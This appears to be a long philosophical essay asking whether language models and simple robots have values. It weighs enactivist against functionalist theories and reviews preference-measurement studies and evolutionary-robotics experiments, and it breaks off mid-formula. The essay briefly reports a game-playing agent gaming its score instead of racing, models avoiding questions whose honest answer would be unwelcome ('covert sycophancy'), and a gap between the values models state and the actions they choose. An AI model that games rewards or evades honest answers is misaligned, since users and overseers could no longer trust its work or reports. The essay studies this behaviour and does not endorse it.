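These accounts are mainly about desires and goals, and people want many things they don't value. In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson described a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, though he sees nothing worthwhile in doing it. According to Watson, a person values what he judges worthwhile when he thinks about it calmly, and his desires may or may not match those judgments.

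Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people are persons because they have desires about their own desires. A smoker who craves a cigarette may also want not to act on the craving. On Frankfurt's view, this second desire puts her on the side of quitting. This offers an answer to whether the craving or the wish to quit is her own, a question the enactive theory of habits left open.

David Lewis later proposed that valuing something is desiring to desire it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this works only if one wants the desire for its own sake, and often one doesn't. A man woken by a drunk in the street may want not to act on his urge to yell, but only because he is afraid of getting a rock through his window. Watson made the more basic objection to Frankfurt that a desire about a desire is still just a desire, so it is unclear why it should be any more the smoker's own than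 the craving.

In Michael Bratman's account, people have long-term plans and policies, including policies about what to count as a reason. A smoker might decide that from now on a craving will not count as a reason when she plans her day. This policy connects what she does today with what she did last month and will do next year. Bratman thinks a policy counts as the person's own standpoint because it connects her life over time in this way.

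Bratman's view makes some persistence part of valuing, since someone who changed her policies every hour wouldn't really have policies. On Watson's view, by contrast, a person could sincerely value something for a single afternoon. Bratman's condition is still modest, and it leaves open whether a policy would survive a large increase in the agent's knowledge or power.

Warren Quinn's 1993 example of Radioman suggests that even desire may require more than a disposition that works together with beliefs. Radioman turns on any radio he finds switched off, though he doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good in doing it. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides from Sorbonne Université, Butlin used this case in 2024 to argue that an artificial agent can represent goals without having desires. Butlin proposed two further conditions for desire. The agent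 must use the state in practical reasoning, and it must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together, for example by giving up a goal that keeps getting in the way of its other goals. The slides raise the question of whether these conditions are necessary for desire or merely typical of human beings.

None of these conditions requires vulnerability. The woman could judge the boy's life worth saving, want to remain someone who cares about children, and have a lifelong policy of answering calls for help. The thermostat meets none of them. The robot in the hallway has a goal in Butlin's sense, but it has no view about whether opening the box is worthwhile. A cat has no view about whether hunting is worthwhile either, so anyone who thinks that cats value things will need a less demanding notion of valuing than Watson's or Bratman's.

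### The mutant that seeks poison

Di Paolo and colleagues use the example of a mutant that pursues poison to argue against the idea that evolution builds values into organisms. They say no mutation could make poison good for an organism without changing what it thrives on. They cite Millikan as someone who explains purposes by evolutionary history.

But a selection-history theorist can agree that the mutant is making a mistake. Its ancestors had a mechanism that steered them towards food, and those that reached food left more descendants, so the mechanism's function is to steer towards food. In the mutant, the same mechanism steers towards poison. No ancestor did better by reaching that poison, so reaching it is not the mechanism's function, and the mechanism is malfunctioning, like a heart that has stopped. The argument refutes the view that whatever an organism's genes make it pursue is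 good for it, but not Millikan's theory, in which the standard for present behaviour is past success.

A causal-role theorist can also reply that if the mutant is complex enough to want things, it wants poison even though poison is bad for it, and that this is no more paradoxical than a smoker wanting cigarettes.

Enactivists have an advantage when an organism changes faster than selection can follow. If a mutation allowed a creature to thrive on a poison, the poison would be good for it immediately, before selection had favoured anything. Similarly, a drug can become good for a patient who comes to depend on it. Selection-history theorists should concede this. Their theory explains what a mechanism is supposed to do, which can differ from what benefits the organism.

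Di Paolo and colleagues also cite Paul Bach-y-Rita's work from 1969, in which blind people learned to perceive visually through a device that turned a camera's image into a pattern of touches on the skin. They ask what built-in mechanism could have given tickling the meaning of light. Probably none did, but if learning can create functions, the relevant history includes the person's own practice with the device, and no mechanism needs to have evolved for this purpose.

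Other cases favour selection history over viability. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims upstream to spawn and dies. The journey ruins its metabolism, but the salmon persists past rapids and waterfalls, as its mechanisms evolved to make it do. This view also more easily explains the father who swims out to save his daughter. If parental concern has the function of protecting children, it can fulfil that function even when the parent dies.

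### Do the norms belong to the designer?

Di Paolo and colleagues argue that a system whose identity a designer has fully specified can only follow the laws of its design, however adaptive it seems. They compare such a design to a railway track. Krude (2025), in *Valuation*, describes a device that illustrates this worry. A small tank releases water through a tube whenever the soil in a flowerpot gets dry. It does this to keep the soil moist so that the plant stays alive. The reason the device should keep the plant alive is that somebody installed it for that purpose.

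Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini accept a similar limit. According to the Sorbonne Université slides, they hold that something has no mental states if another agent's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. This rules out a marionette, because a puppeteer intends each of its movements, but not artificial agents whose designers had no beliefs about their particular outputs. The watering device seems to pass too, since nobody decides that it should release water on a particular day. Meeting the requirement therefore doesn't show that something has norms of its own.

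Trained systems give a better reason to doubt that the norms are always the designer's, because they can learn to pursue something the designer did not want, even when the designer chose the reward. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. They wanted it to win races, but it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It scored more than human players without finishing the course.

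An enactivist can reply that the score still came from outside the agent, but so did much of what people care about. Evolution gave us a taste for sugar, and parents teach their children to be honest. Unlike a designer, evolution has no intentions, but it isn't clear why that should matter. If we discovered that engineers from another planet had created the first humans to work in mines, we would still love our children, and that love would still be our own.

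The designer's role therefore doesn't by itself show that a norm isn't the system's own. The enactivist can still say that the child, unlike the boat program, already had a life of her own into which she could fit what she was taught. That may be right, but it repeats the original claim about self-maintenance, and the fact that someone designed the program gives that claim no further support.

### Could a value matter to nobody?

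Enactivists can object that something may play the role of a value without mattering to anyone. If someone takes the box away, the robot in the hallway will gradually lower its estimates and start turning right, but it doesn't seem to have suffered a loss.

If "mattering" means that someone feels the loss, the objection is about consciousness. Some theories of desire require consciousness. Galen Strawson's, for example, ties desire to dispositions to feel pleasure and displeasure, which implies that an unfeeling robot wants nothing. But the woman in the burning house feels a great deal, so requiring consciousness doesn't support requiring vulnerability.

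If having something at stake means being better or worse off depending on what happens, the robot may well have nothing at stake. But neither does the woman, and the boy's rescue still matters to her.

It might also mean that the loss affects other things the agent cares about. The woman would grieve for the boy, go over what she could have done and perhaps live differently afterwards. The robot only changes some numbers and turns the other way. A functionalist can agree that the box doesn't matter to the robot, and say this is because the robot's goal is connected to so little else.

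Krude finds a functional, third-person analysis incomplete for a different reason. Krude considers a malfunctioning bacterium and turns to enactivism to add a first-person aspect to valuing. But if this aspect must be felt, self-maintenance doesn't obviously provide it, because a bacterium has to maintain itself and many enactivists doubt that it experiences anything.

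## Do the trained dispositions of language models count as values?

If a language model refuses to help poison a neighbour's dog because of a value, it isn't obvious what has that value. It could be the weights (the numbers that training has set), the single conversation in which the model refuses, or the character that training produces, such as the polite and rather cautious assistant that most users meet.

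### Weights, conversations and characters

A language model's weights are a file that does nothing until someone runs it. That alone doesn't rule out their having values, because an honest woman is still honest in dreamless sleep. We call her honest because of what she would do if someone woke her and asked her a question, and the weights likewise determine what the model would do if someone ran it. But the same weights that produce refusals can also produce a convincing speech for a poisoner in a crime novel. Anyone who credits the weights with kindness has to explain why they don't have the poisoner's cruelty too.

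A conversation is a process and, unlike the weights, changes while the model is in use. Its short duration need not disqualify it from having values on Gary Watson's account of valuing, but probably would on Michael Bratman's, which requires lasting policies.

The character a model plays seems the best candidate for the holder of its values. It recurs in millions of conversations, and it is roughly what people have in mind when they call a model honest. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) cites research in which a model's behaviour largely matches the persona it is imitating. A functionalist can accept the character as the holder because she thinks of a value as a pattern of causes and effects. An enactivist needs an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings, and a pattern running in ten thousand places at once doesn't look like one. Barandiaran and Almendros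 also have trouble finding an individual in the input, the blocks of operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing.

### Copying, pausing and restoring

In *AIs are not people*, Belrose (2026) draws a related contrast between software and organisms. Anyone with access to a program can copy it, reset it and run it again from the same point, whereas nobody can reverse an organism's learning and forgetting. Belrose concludes that AI can never be conscious or have moral status. The contrast also affects whether a model is precarious in the enactivist sense.

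If an operator stops a model mid-sentence and restarts it a year later from a saved copy, it continues with the same next-word probabilities as before. The model didn't deteriorate while it was stopped, so its activity can't have been what kept it from deteriorating. Similarly, a user can delete the last ten messages of a conversation that went badly and try again. The new attempt carries no trace of the old one, whereas a bacterium can't recover the energy it spent chasing saccharin.

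Being able to copy and restore something suggests that it isn't precarious, but doesn't prove it. A player can save a Game of Life grid and restore it later, and a glider on it will still break up if its squares stop supporting one another. If a machine could copy a bacterium atom by atom, the original and the copy would both need to eat. The case against the model rests on its processes not keeping one another going.

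Belrose, who is stricter than most enactivists, grants that AI systems might perpetuate themselves for billions of years but denies that they would matter morally, because programs would control them. Belrose argues partly that history distinguishes real things from fakes, such as a banknote from a perfect forgery. But a language model also has a history, and on selection-history accounts of the mind, training is the kind of history that can give a state its function. Belrose discounts this history because people impose designs on computers, while organisms organise themselves. That reason is less persuasive for dispositions that nobody designed, and language models appear to have some.

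For a functionalist, copying an agent raises few questions beyond how many agents there are. If someone duplicated the invulnerable woman outside the burning house, two women would want to save the boy.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and Almendros assess language models against the conditions for agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set out in 2009, which are individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde based these conditions on an idea they found to be shared by existing definitions of agency, that of a system that does something by itself according to some goals or norms.

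*Individuality* requires a system to produce itself, or at least sustain itself, and so to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A language model doesn't meet this requirement because people and other machines maintain it. Barandiaran and Almendros add that its activity doesn't directly affect it. That is true of the weights but not of a conversation, where every word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. This still isn't self-maintenance, because the conversation would continue even if the model wrote nonsense.

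*Normativity* requires that a system be at risk of degrading unless it acts, and that it be sensitive to this risk. ChatGPT runs no such risk, and the error measure used to train it came from outside the system. A functionalist can accept this and still deny that values require normativity in this sense. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves allow norms that don't come from metabolism. In their example, a philosopher struggling to write a good paper about GPT follows a norm that comes from the mesh of habits that makes up his identity. If habits are enough for normativity in his case, a model might meet the condition through habits of its own.

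*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the source of what it does. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the movement serves the patient's needs but isn't the patient's action. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a bare model as something that a prompt sets rolling downhill.

The condition that an agent be the source of its own activity counts less against a model once it has memory and tools, as Barandiaran and Almendros grant. Wang and colleagues gave 20 models "free time" in a closed computing environment with a web browser and a command line. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical pictures or run cellular automata, including the Game of Life, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Someone had to start each session, but nobody suggested these activities, so the models can still be their source, just as a woman woken by an alarm clock is still the source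 of what she does with her morning.

### Purpose-structured and purpose-bound

Barandiaran and Almendros think language models do more than repeat text. They call a model's output *purpose-structured* because the model learned from text written by people with purposes, and its own text has the same structure. They also call the output *purpose-bound* because fine-tuning keeps it within limits, so people can interpret it as following norms.

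The refusal to help poison the dog is both purpose-structured and purpose-bound. It is purpose-structured because the model declines, gives a reason and suggests talking to the neighbour, in the order that a concerned person might. It is purpose-bound because human writing also contains instructions for poisoning animals, and fine-tuning has made the model unlikely to produce them. In their view, however, the model has no concern about whether the dog lives.

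These terms describe where the form of the answer came from but don't show that concern is missing. A child's first polite refusals also copy what adults say, and her parents' approval keeps them within bounds. To distinguish the child from the model, Barandiaran and Almendros have to appeal to precariousness.

### Do models notice their mistakes?

A model can usually find an error in its earlier output when asked to look, but according to Barandiaran and Almendros it never "realizes" its mistake unprompted. They take this as a sign that it has no norms of its own.

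This is no longer true. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often stop partway, reject a step and try another without being asked. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models began to re-examine its earlier steps after training that rewarded correct answers in the required format. Barandiaran and Almendros also mention that developers now build self-evaluation into such models, which is hard to reconcile with "never".

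The fact that reasoning models can catch some of their own mistakes does little to weaken the enactive position, because failing to notice mistakes was never good evidence that a system lacks norms of its own. A bacterium that swims after saccharin doesn't notice its mistake, and enactivists still say it has such norms. A reasoning model that catches a slip in its arithmetic does something the bacterium can't, but the slip would not have brought the model any closer to breaking down. Noticing mistakes supports the functionalist case more directly, since it shows that a model can use one internal state to check and change another.

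### Talking without anything at stake

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, make a similar case about language. They reject two assumptions they see behind claims about language models: that a language is a complete thing one could model, and that data can capture all of it. On the enactive view, language is something people do together, and it requires embodiment, participation and precariousness. Each remark eases one tension between the speakers and usually creates another. In a job interview, for instance, a candidate who jokes to break the silence may then have to show that she is serious.

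One of Birhane and McGann's examples is "algospeak", the coded vocabulary people use on heavily controlled online platforms, such as "unalive" for "kill". Someone who chooses the wrong word may lose her account or income. Birhane and McGann call this kind of exposure to social or physical harm *precarity*, and they distinguish it from the technical notion of precariousness. A language model can also write "unalive", but it doesn't face this risk because it has no account to lose.

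They compare language models to aircraft, from which we learn little about how hummingbirds fly. The comparison is fair, but a functionalist will point out that aircraft do fly. A machine could value things by different means if valuing is like flying, but not if it is like being a hummingbird. Neither the comparison nor the rest of their argument, which concerns what it takes to be a speaker, settles which of these valuing is like.

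The October 2026 study by Cuffari and colleagues examines how talking to chatbots affects people. A friend who hears about the same problem for the eleventh time may get bored or worried, and may try to change how you see it without hurting you. A chatbot can keep the same tone indefinitely. The researchers say this lack of friction leaves the human with more of the work of making meaning, and they call the result "susceptive sense-making". They accept that models sometimes disagree with people. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, contradicted Musk about Gaza, and models argue with people who think the earth is flat. The researchers consider this a different kind of friction because the model isn't protecting a friendship or a view of itself.

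People sometimes supply even a simple device's side of a conversation, as users of automated insulin systems did in a study cited by Cuffari and colleagues. Macrine (2026) proposes an explanation for why this is so hard to resist with chatbots. Throughout human evolution, only living, vulnerable beings produced fluent speech that responded to what one had just said, so our brains learned to treat such speech as a sign of an agent. Language models now produce such speech without being vulnerable. Macrine predicts that people will keep seeing agency in them even when they know better, and therefore recommends changing the interfaces instead of educating the users.

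The hypothesis still needs testing, but the warning is sensible. A user's strong impression that a chatbot cares about her is poor evidence that it does, since she would probably have that impression either way. For the same reason, explaining the impression doesn't show that it is false.

### Ranking five hundred outcomes

Experiments that count a model's choices are less exposed to this problem. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they preferred. The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any bias towards one position.

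They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce each model's choices. In their formula, every outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two outcomes into a probability. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula then gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If the parrot's average were 2, the figure would be about 98%.

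The researchers also counted cycles, in which a model prefers a parrot to a kayak, the kayak to a bicycle, and the bicycle to the parrot. A model choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models did so in less than 1%.

This is good evidence of consistency within one kind of test, but weak evidence of valuing, since a program that always picked the alphabetically first option would produce no cycles. Two other results are more informative about the role these rankings play. Mazeika and colleagues could predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity while it processed the description. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a museum, and the largest models named their own highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. The rankings therefore carry over to open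 questions, though these are still questions about what the model would choose.

### When the question changes

Mazeika and colleagues also estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that forcing the model to choose had produced this result. When they had GPT-4o compare pairs of countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

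Neither result on its own is enough to show what the model really values. A mother who says she loves her children equally, but points at one when a gunman makes her choose, hasn't necessarily revealed a favourite, and her usual answer doesn't prove that she has none. Both of GPT-4o's response patterns are dispositions, and the indifferent one counts as a value at least as plausibly as the ranking does.

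Khan and colleagues gave five models survey questions about social attitudes and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words. These small changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between people of different countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person whose answers changed that much with the format of the questions would seem not to have views on them.

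Changing the task has a more orderly effect. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices, either with no setting or while supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across 1.2 million decisions, the broad order of outcomes from different categories stayed the same, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn a rate of two lives for one into about five for one.

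The setting affected all the models in some of the same ways. On subjective questions, such as which country has better "vibes", every model leaned further towards the Global South when writing a video script than it did on average. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that researchers have measured a family of stances that depend on context. People also express themselves differently in a school essay and on Reddit, and a ghostwriter doesn't change her values whenever she changes clients. But we can observe what a ghostwriter cares about in her life outside her commissions, whereas even the neutral setting for a model is another prompt.

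Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, compared several methods of measuring models' values, using 5,144 situations and 35 model configurations. Seventeen configurations gave usable data on behaviour. In ten of these, the relation between what the model endorsed and what it chose held across different sets of situations. A model's ratings predicted its choices between conflicting values better than they predicted what it wrote spontaneously. The order of the options affected the choices of all seventeen. The researchers found reproducible behaviour but no single set of values that appeared with every method. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly found that the apparent consistency of a model's values depended heavily on how researchers asked about them.

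### Values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used real conversations instead of artificial questions to study Claude, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for judgement and not just facts. Another copy of Claude then labelled the values in each answer. For example, if a user complained about her job and the model suggested reshaping her role, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers agreed with the labels in 98.8% of the cases they checked.

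The analysis identified 3,307 different values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9% and "transparency" in 17.4%. Most of the others were rare and tied to particular tasks, such as "healthy boundaries" in advice about relationships. The most common values varied least between tasks, which fits the idea that a fairly constant character holds them.

Some of the values the researchers counted as Claude's may be the user's. When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of cases. When it strongly resisted them, which happened in 3.0% of conversations, it did so in only 1.2% of cases. Resistance is therefore better evidence of Claude's own dispositions than support is. An assistant that praises authenticity to someone who has just praised it may only be agreeable, but agreeableness can't explain why it objects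 when a user asks for help with hacking.

Huang and colleagues define a value as any consideration about what is good or right that appears to influence an answer. They make no claim about what is inside the model, so an enactivist can accept all the study's results and still call them a catalogue of purpose-structured text.

### Do the preferences do anything?

A causal-role theorist wants to know whether a preference affects what the model does when nobody is asking about preferences. Wang and colleagues partly tested this by making 20 models carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, a model could choose to do a task a certain number of times or twice as many. The models were more likely to pick the short version if the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The effect remained among tasks that required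 the same amount of text, so it wasn't just a preference for writing less.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Other things being equal, they avoided a question about six times out of seven if an honest answer to it would be unwelcome. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids having to give bad news rather than flattering anyone. Nearly all the models also preferred questions that led to the kind of writing they produced when free to choose a topic. When asked to write about anything, the 20 models produced 400 essays, and the model that labelled them called 336 "contemplative". The most common subject was memory.

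Wang and colleagues argue that developers had no reason to train many of these preferences, since customers want tedious work done. This weakens the objection that a model's norms are only its designer's. But the researchers couldn't test the models as they were before fine-tuning, so they can't rule out that the preferences came from the earlier training data. A liking for quiet essays about memory, for example, might come straight from the books and blogs in that data. It is also unclear whether doing a tedious task is bad for the model in any way. The researchers say that the choices have real consequences for the models, but the consequence is that the model produces one text instead of another.

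Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried using models' preferences as a reward. They first ranked outcomes by each of seven models' preferences, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcome.

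| What the researchers varied | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is no better than chance. The models could do better work, and did when urged to, but they didn't when it would bring about an outcome they had ranked highly. Similarly, a man who says he would love to see a hospital built, but works no harder when his work would pay for it, may think a hospital would be good without much wanting one.

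The last row supports the opposite conclusion. The models did worse when success would fund something harmful, even though nobody had told them to, and the effect remained after the researchers removed outright refusals. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this disposition probably came from training. It affects how well a model writes an essay on an unrelated subject, which is much closer to the role of a value than a ranking of countries that a model gives only when asked.

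Watching what a model does reveals more about its values than asking about them. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shen, Clark and Mitra, which found a substantial gap between the values that language models state and the actions they choose. The gap shows that one can't establish a model's values just by asking about them. It doesn't prove that a model lacks the values it states, since people also do things they think wrong.

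### Are the dispositions like habits?

The enactive theory of habits offers a middle position, on which a disposition could be a source of value if it sustained itself through practice. A smoker's habit, for example, might fade after three months without the coffee breaks that prompt it. A language model's tendency to refuse requests wouldn't meet this condition, because it would stay the same after three months without a request, and a thousand refusals wouldn't strengthen it.

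Something more like a habit can form within a conversation. Once the model has refused, its refusal is part of the text it reads, which can make another refusal more likely. Chetvergov and colleagues found that all seventeen configurations preferred their own earlier answers to alternatives written by someone else. But giving an answer may not have strengthened the tendency to give it. The same weights produced and judged the answer, so the model might have preferred that answer even if it had never given it.

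Reinforcement learning resembles habit formation more closely, since the model's behaviour affects how it behaves later. But an outside reward determines which behaviour grows stronger, whereas a smoker's habit grows stronger through smoking alone.

### What each theory implies

Functionalist theories differ on this question, partly because they concern different stages of a model's lifecycle. In pretraining, the model's prediction doesn't affect which text comes next, so the model resembles the picture-sorting program that Patrick Butlin said has no goals. If training gives a model goals in Butlin's sense, it probably does so when the model learns from the consequences of a series of its own actions.

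| View | Do the trained dispositions count as values? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Enactivism based on self-production | No, because the model doesn't produce or maintain itself. | A machine that rebuilds its own parts and acts when it is close to breaking down |
| Enactivism that includes habits | No, apart from a faint resemblance within a conversation. | Dispositions that fade without practice and that the model acts to keep up |
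| Causal-role functionalism | Some may. Harm avoidance is a better candidate than the rankings of countries. | Evidence that harm avoidance has no link to planning, or that the rankings affect effort after all |
| Interpretationism | Yes for broad tendencies that help predict behaviour, no for exact exchange rates. | Predictions based on the supposed values failing in new situations |
| Reward-based learning | On Butlin's account, possibly, if reinforcement learning taught the model to act for consequences. On Schroeder's, probably not once learning has stopped. | Evidence about what the model learned from reward, or a model that keeps learning in use |
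| Selection history | Yes, if training kept a disposition because of its effects and it works together with something like beliefs. | Evidence that the disposition is a by-product, as the aversion to tedium may be |
| Valuing as reflective judgement or long-term policy | Not established. The gap between the values that models state and what they do counts against it. | A model whose considered judgements reliably govern its conduct across tasks |

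## Does vulnerability keep values stable?

A chess program may count a queen as worth nine pawns. It will use that figure in every game unless someone edits it, but few people would say that it values queens. A monarch caterpillar eats milkweed leaves, and the butterfly it turns into drinks nectar and can no longer chew a leaf. Enactivists hold that the insect does value its food at both stages, so its values change as it develops.

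Anyone who predicts, as Heylighen does, that values last better in organisms than in machines must also explain what keeps those values stable. The most plausible explanation is that organisms correct deviations from them. An animal that stops eating gets hungry, and hunger drives it to eat again. If someone changes a chess program's value for a queen from nine pawns to two, the program will play badly, but nothing in it will restore the original value.

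Enactivists have built two simulated robots that help us judge this idea. Both lost their tendency to seek light, and one recovered it.

### A robot with a progress signal

*"Value Signals" and Adaptation* (Rohde and Di Paolo, 2006) examines Gerald Edelman's proposal that brains contain "value systems", groups of cells that evolution has set up to signal when something is going well. One such system might become active when a hand gets close to the object it is reaching for. The signal then strengthens the connections that produced the movement. The value system doesn't learn from its own signal, so it provides a fixed standard while the rest of the brain changes, which looks like a good way to keep a value stable.

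The robot in their simulation is round and has two wheels and two light sensors. Each sensor registers only whether there is light on its side, not how bright or far away the light is. The robot is 4 units wide, and lights appear one at a time, between 40 and 120 units away. A small network of artificial neurons turns the sensor readings into wheel speeds. One extra neuron produces a signal between 0 and 1, which at first has no effect.

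Rohde and Di Paolo used simulated evolution to design the network. A program scored 30 networks, kept the best third, refilled the population with altered copies of them, and repeated the process. A network's score depended mainly on how well it approached the lights multiplied by how well its signal tracked the robot's progress towards them, so a network that did only one of these scored almost nothing.

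The network they analysed in detail has sensors that connect directly to the motors and to the signal neuron, with nothing in between.

| Sensors that detect light | What the robot does | Signal | The usual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Drives slowly forward, drifting right | about 0 | It hasn't found the light. |
| Right only | Turns sharply right | about 0 | It is still turning to find the light. |
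| Both | Drives almost straight | about 0.5 | It is approaching the light. |
| Left only | Turns left | about 0.8 | It has reached the light and is circling it. |

As the robot approaches the light, the light repeatedly leaves the right sensor's range. Each time, the signal briefly rises to 0.8 while the robot turns slightly left. The straight stretches between these turns get shorter as the robot gets closer, so the signal's average rises. If both sensors detect the light four-fifths of the time and only the left one detects it the rest of the time, the average is 0.56. If the split is even, the average is 0.65. The signal therefore tracks distance closely, although the robot cannot measure distance.

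The signal's rule treats light on the left as good and light on the right as bad, which works only because of how this robot drives. The first experiment already hinted at trouble, because the signal rose as soon as a light jumped to the robot's left, even though the robot was still far away. Rohde and Di Paolo call this "justified optimism", because the robot would soon have arrived.

### How the signal came to stand for something else

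In the second experiment, Rohde and Di Paolo used the signal to guide learning. They left the signal neuron unchanged, let only the three connections from the sensors to the motors evolve, and now scored each network by its own signal. Light-seeking decayed rapidly, although the connections changed very little. After 50 generations the robot was avoiding the light and driving around it in a large circle. If a high signal had simply meant "close to the light", the robots should have gone on seeking light.

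This scored well because of the angles of the sensors. Each sensor covers half a circle. One points 60 degrees left of straight ahead and the other 60 degrees right, so only the left sensor detects a light between 30 and 150 degrees to the robot's left. A robot that drives anticlockwise around a light always has it at 90 degrees to the left, so the signal is 0.8 whether the circle is 5 units across or 200.

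Rohde and Di Paolo call what happened *semantic drift*, a change in what an internal value signal stands for, caused by changes in the behaviour around it. It proceeds in a loop:

1. At first, the robot has the light on its left alone mainly when it has arrived, so a high signal goes with being close.
2. A small change to a connection keeps the light on the left for more of the time without bringing the robot as close. This raises the signal, so evolution keeps the change.
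3. In the altered robot, a high signal is a slightly worse guide to being close.
4. The worse guide then selects the next change, and the loop repeats until closeness no longer matters.

The rule inside the signal neuron stayed the same throughout. The robot's "value" therefore persisted if it was having light only on its left, but not if it was being near the light, which is how anyone watching the first robot would have described it.

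Another experiment helps explain why the decay was so fast. Rohde and Di Paolo took robots that were already good at finding lights and evolved a progress signal in them. They fixed the driving in some runs and let it keep evolving in others. The robots with fixed driving did better on average at both tasks. Rohde and Di Paolo had expected the opposite, since the other robots could adjust their driving to make progress easier to judge. But small variations in driving were enough to spoil the signal. So when the signal guided learning, each change to the driving also damaged the standard used to select the next change.

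The experiment shows that semantic drift can happen, but not how common it is. The researchers chose their robot for its simplicity, although its way of judging progress was the one that evolved most often. Di Paolo and colleagues later called the decay "hardly surprising" given how the signal worked.

The result also doesn't favour enactivism over functionalism, because functionalists should expect a state's role to change when its connections to other states and to behaviour change. It does count against a narrower idea that some functionalists and engineers may find attractive, that a value can be located in one part of a system and stay the same while everything around it changes.

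A variation on the experiment shows how looking for values inside a network can mislead. When Rohde and Di Paolo let the signal neuron influence other neurons, some of the robots came to depend on it to reach lights. The neuron was passing on an inverted copy of the right sensor's reading, which helped the robot turn left, and its activity matched the robot's success only by accident. An investigator who noticed that match, and found that the robot could not reach lights without the neuron, might wrongly conclude that the robot was using it to judge its own progress.

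### The price of a fixed standard

Rohde and Di Paolo concede that a value system can keep its meaning if a designer wires it rigidly enough. Some earlier robots with a narrow range of behaviour worked this way. A bumper switch, for example, closes when a robot hits a wall, however the robot drives, so a robot learning to avoid closing the switch will keep learning to avoid walls.

They name two problems with a rigid standard. It suits only situations that its designer or the robot's ancestors have met, so the system cannot form new values. In living things, a fixed value system would also have to be exempt from the body's constant replacement of its material. If a random change altered the value system slightly, the rest of the organism would have no standard of its own by which to notice.

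Being unable to acquire new values may not be a drawback for an agent meant to be stable, since it has one less way of losing its old ones. The idea that vulnerability keeps values in place also faces a problem. Because a living system is precarious, its parts need continual rebuilding, and each round of rebuilding can introduce errors. A machine that isn't precarious doesn't need this rebuilding, so it can hold a standard fixed more easily.

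### Would a battery have helped?

Nothing was at stake for the light-seeking robot. Suppose instead that its battery charged only near a light, and that the robot broke down permanently when the battery ran out. It would then need light to survive, but the drifted robot's signal would still be 0.8 as it circled in the dark on its last charge. It would be no better off than the bacterium that swims toward saccharin.

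Vulnerability would have made the drift fatal but would not have prevented it. Preventing it would require the falling charge to change how the robot drives. That depends on a link between the battery and the connections, which an engineer could also build into a robot that kept running at zero charge.

Breakdowns could still stabilise light-seeking in a large population. If robots that drifted away from the light broke down and the others left copies, most robots would still be seeking light after a thousand generations. But this would be stability in the population, and natural selection might produce it even if no individual robot could correct its own drift.

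### A robot that recovered

The second robot uses an idea from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who built a machine called the homeostat in the late 1940s. It had four units, connected so that each affected the others, and each unit had a magnet that could swing from side to side. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch replaced that unit's electrical settings with others that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switching continued until the settings kept all four magnets near the centre. If Ashby reversed a connection, the switching usually led to a new arrangement that worked.

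Di Paolo, in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), gave the neurons of a simulated robot a similar property. A neuron's connections change only when its activity leaves a certain range.

Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, give a formula for a later version of this mechanism. The change in the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j* is

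Δw = η × zᵢ × p(zⱼ)

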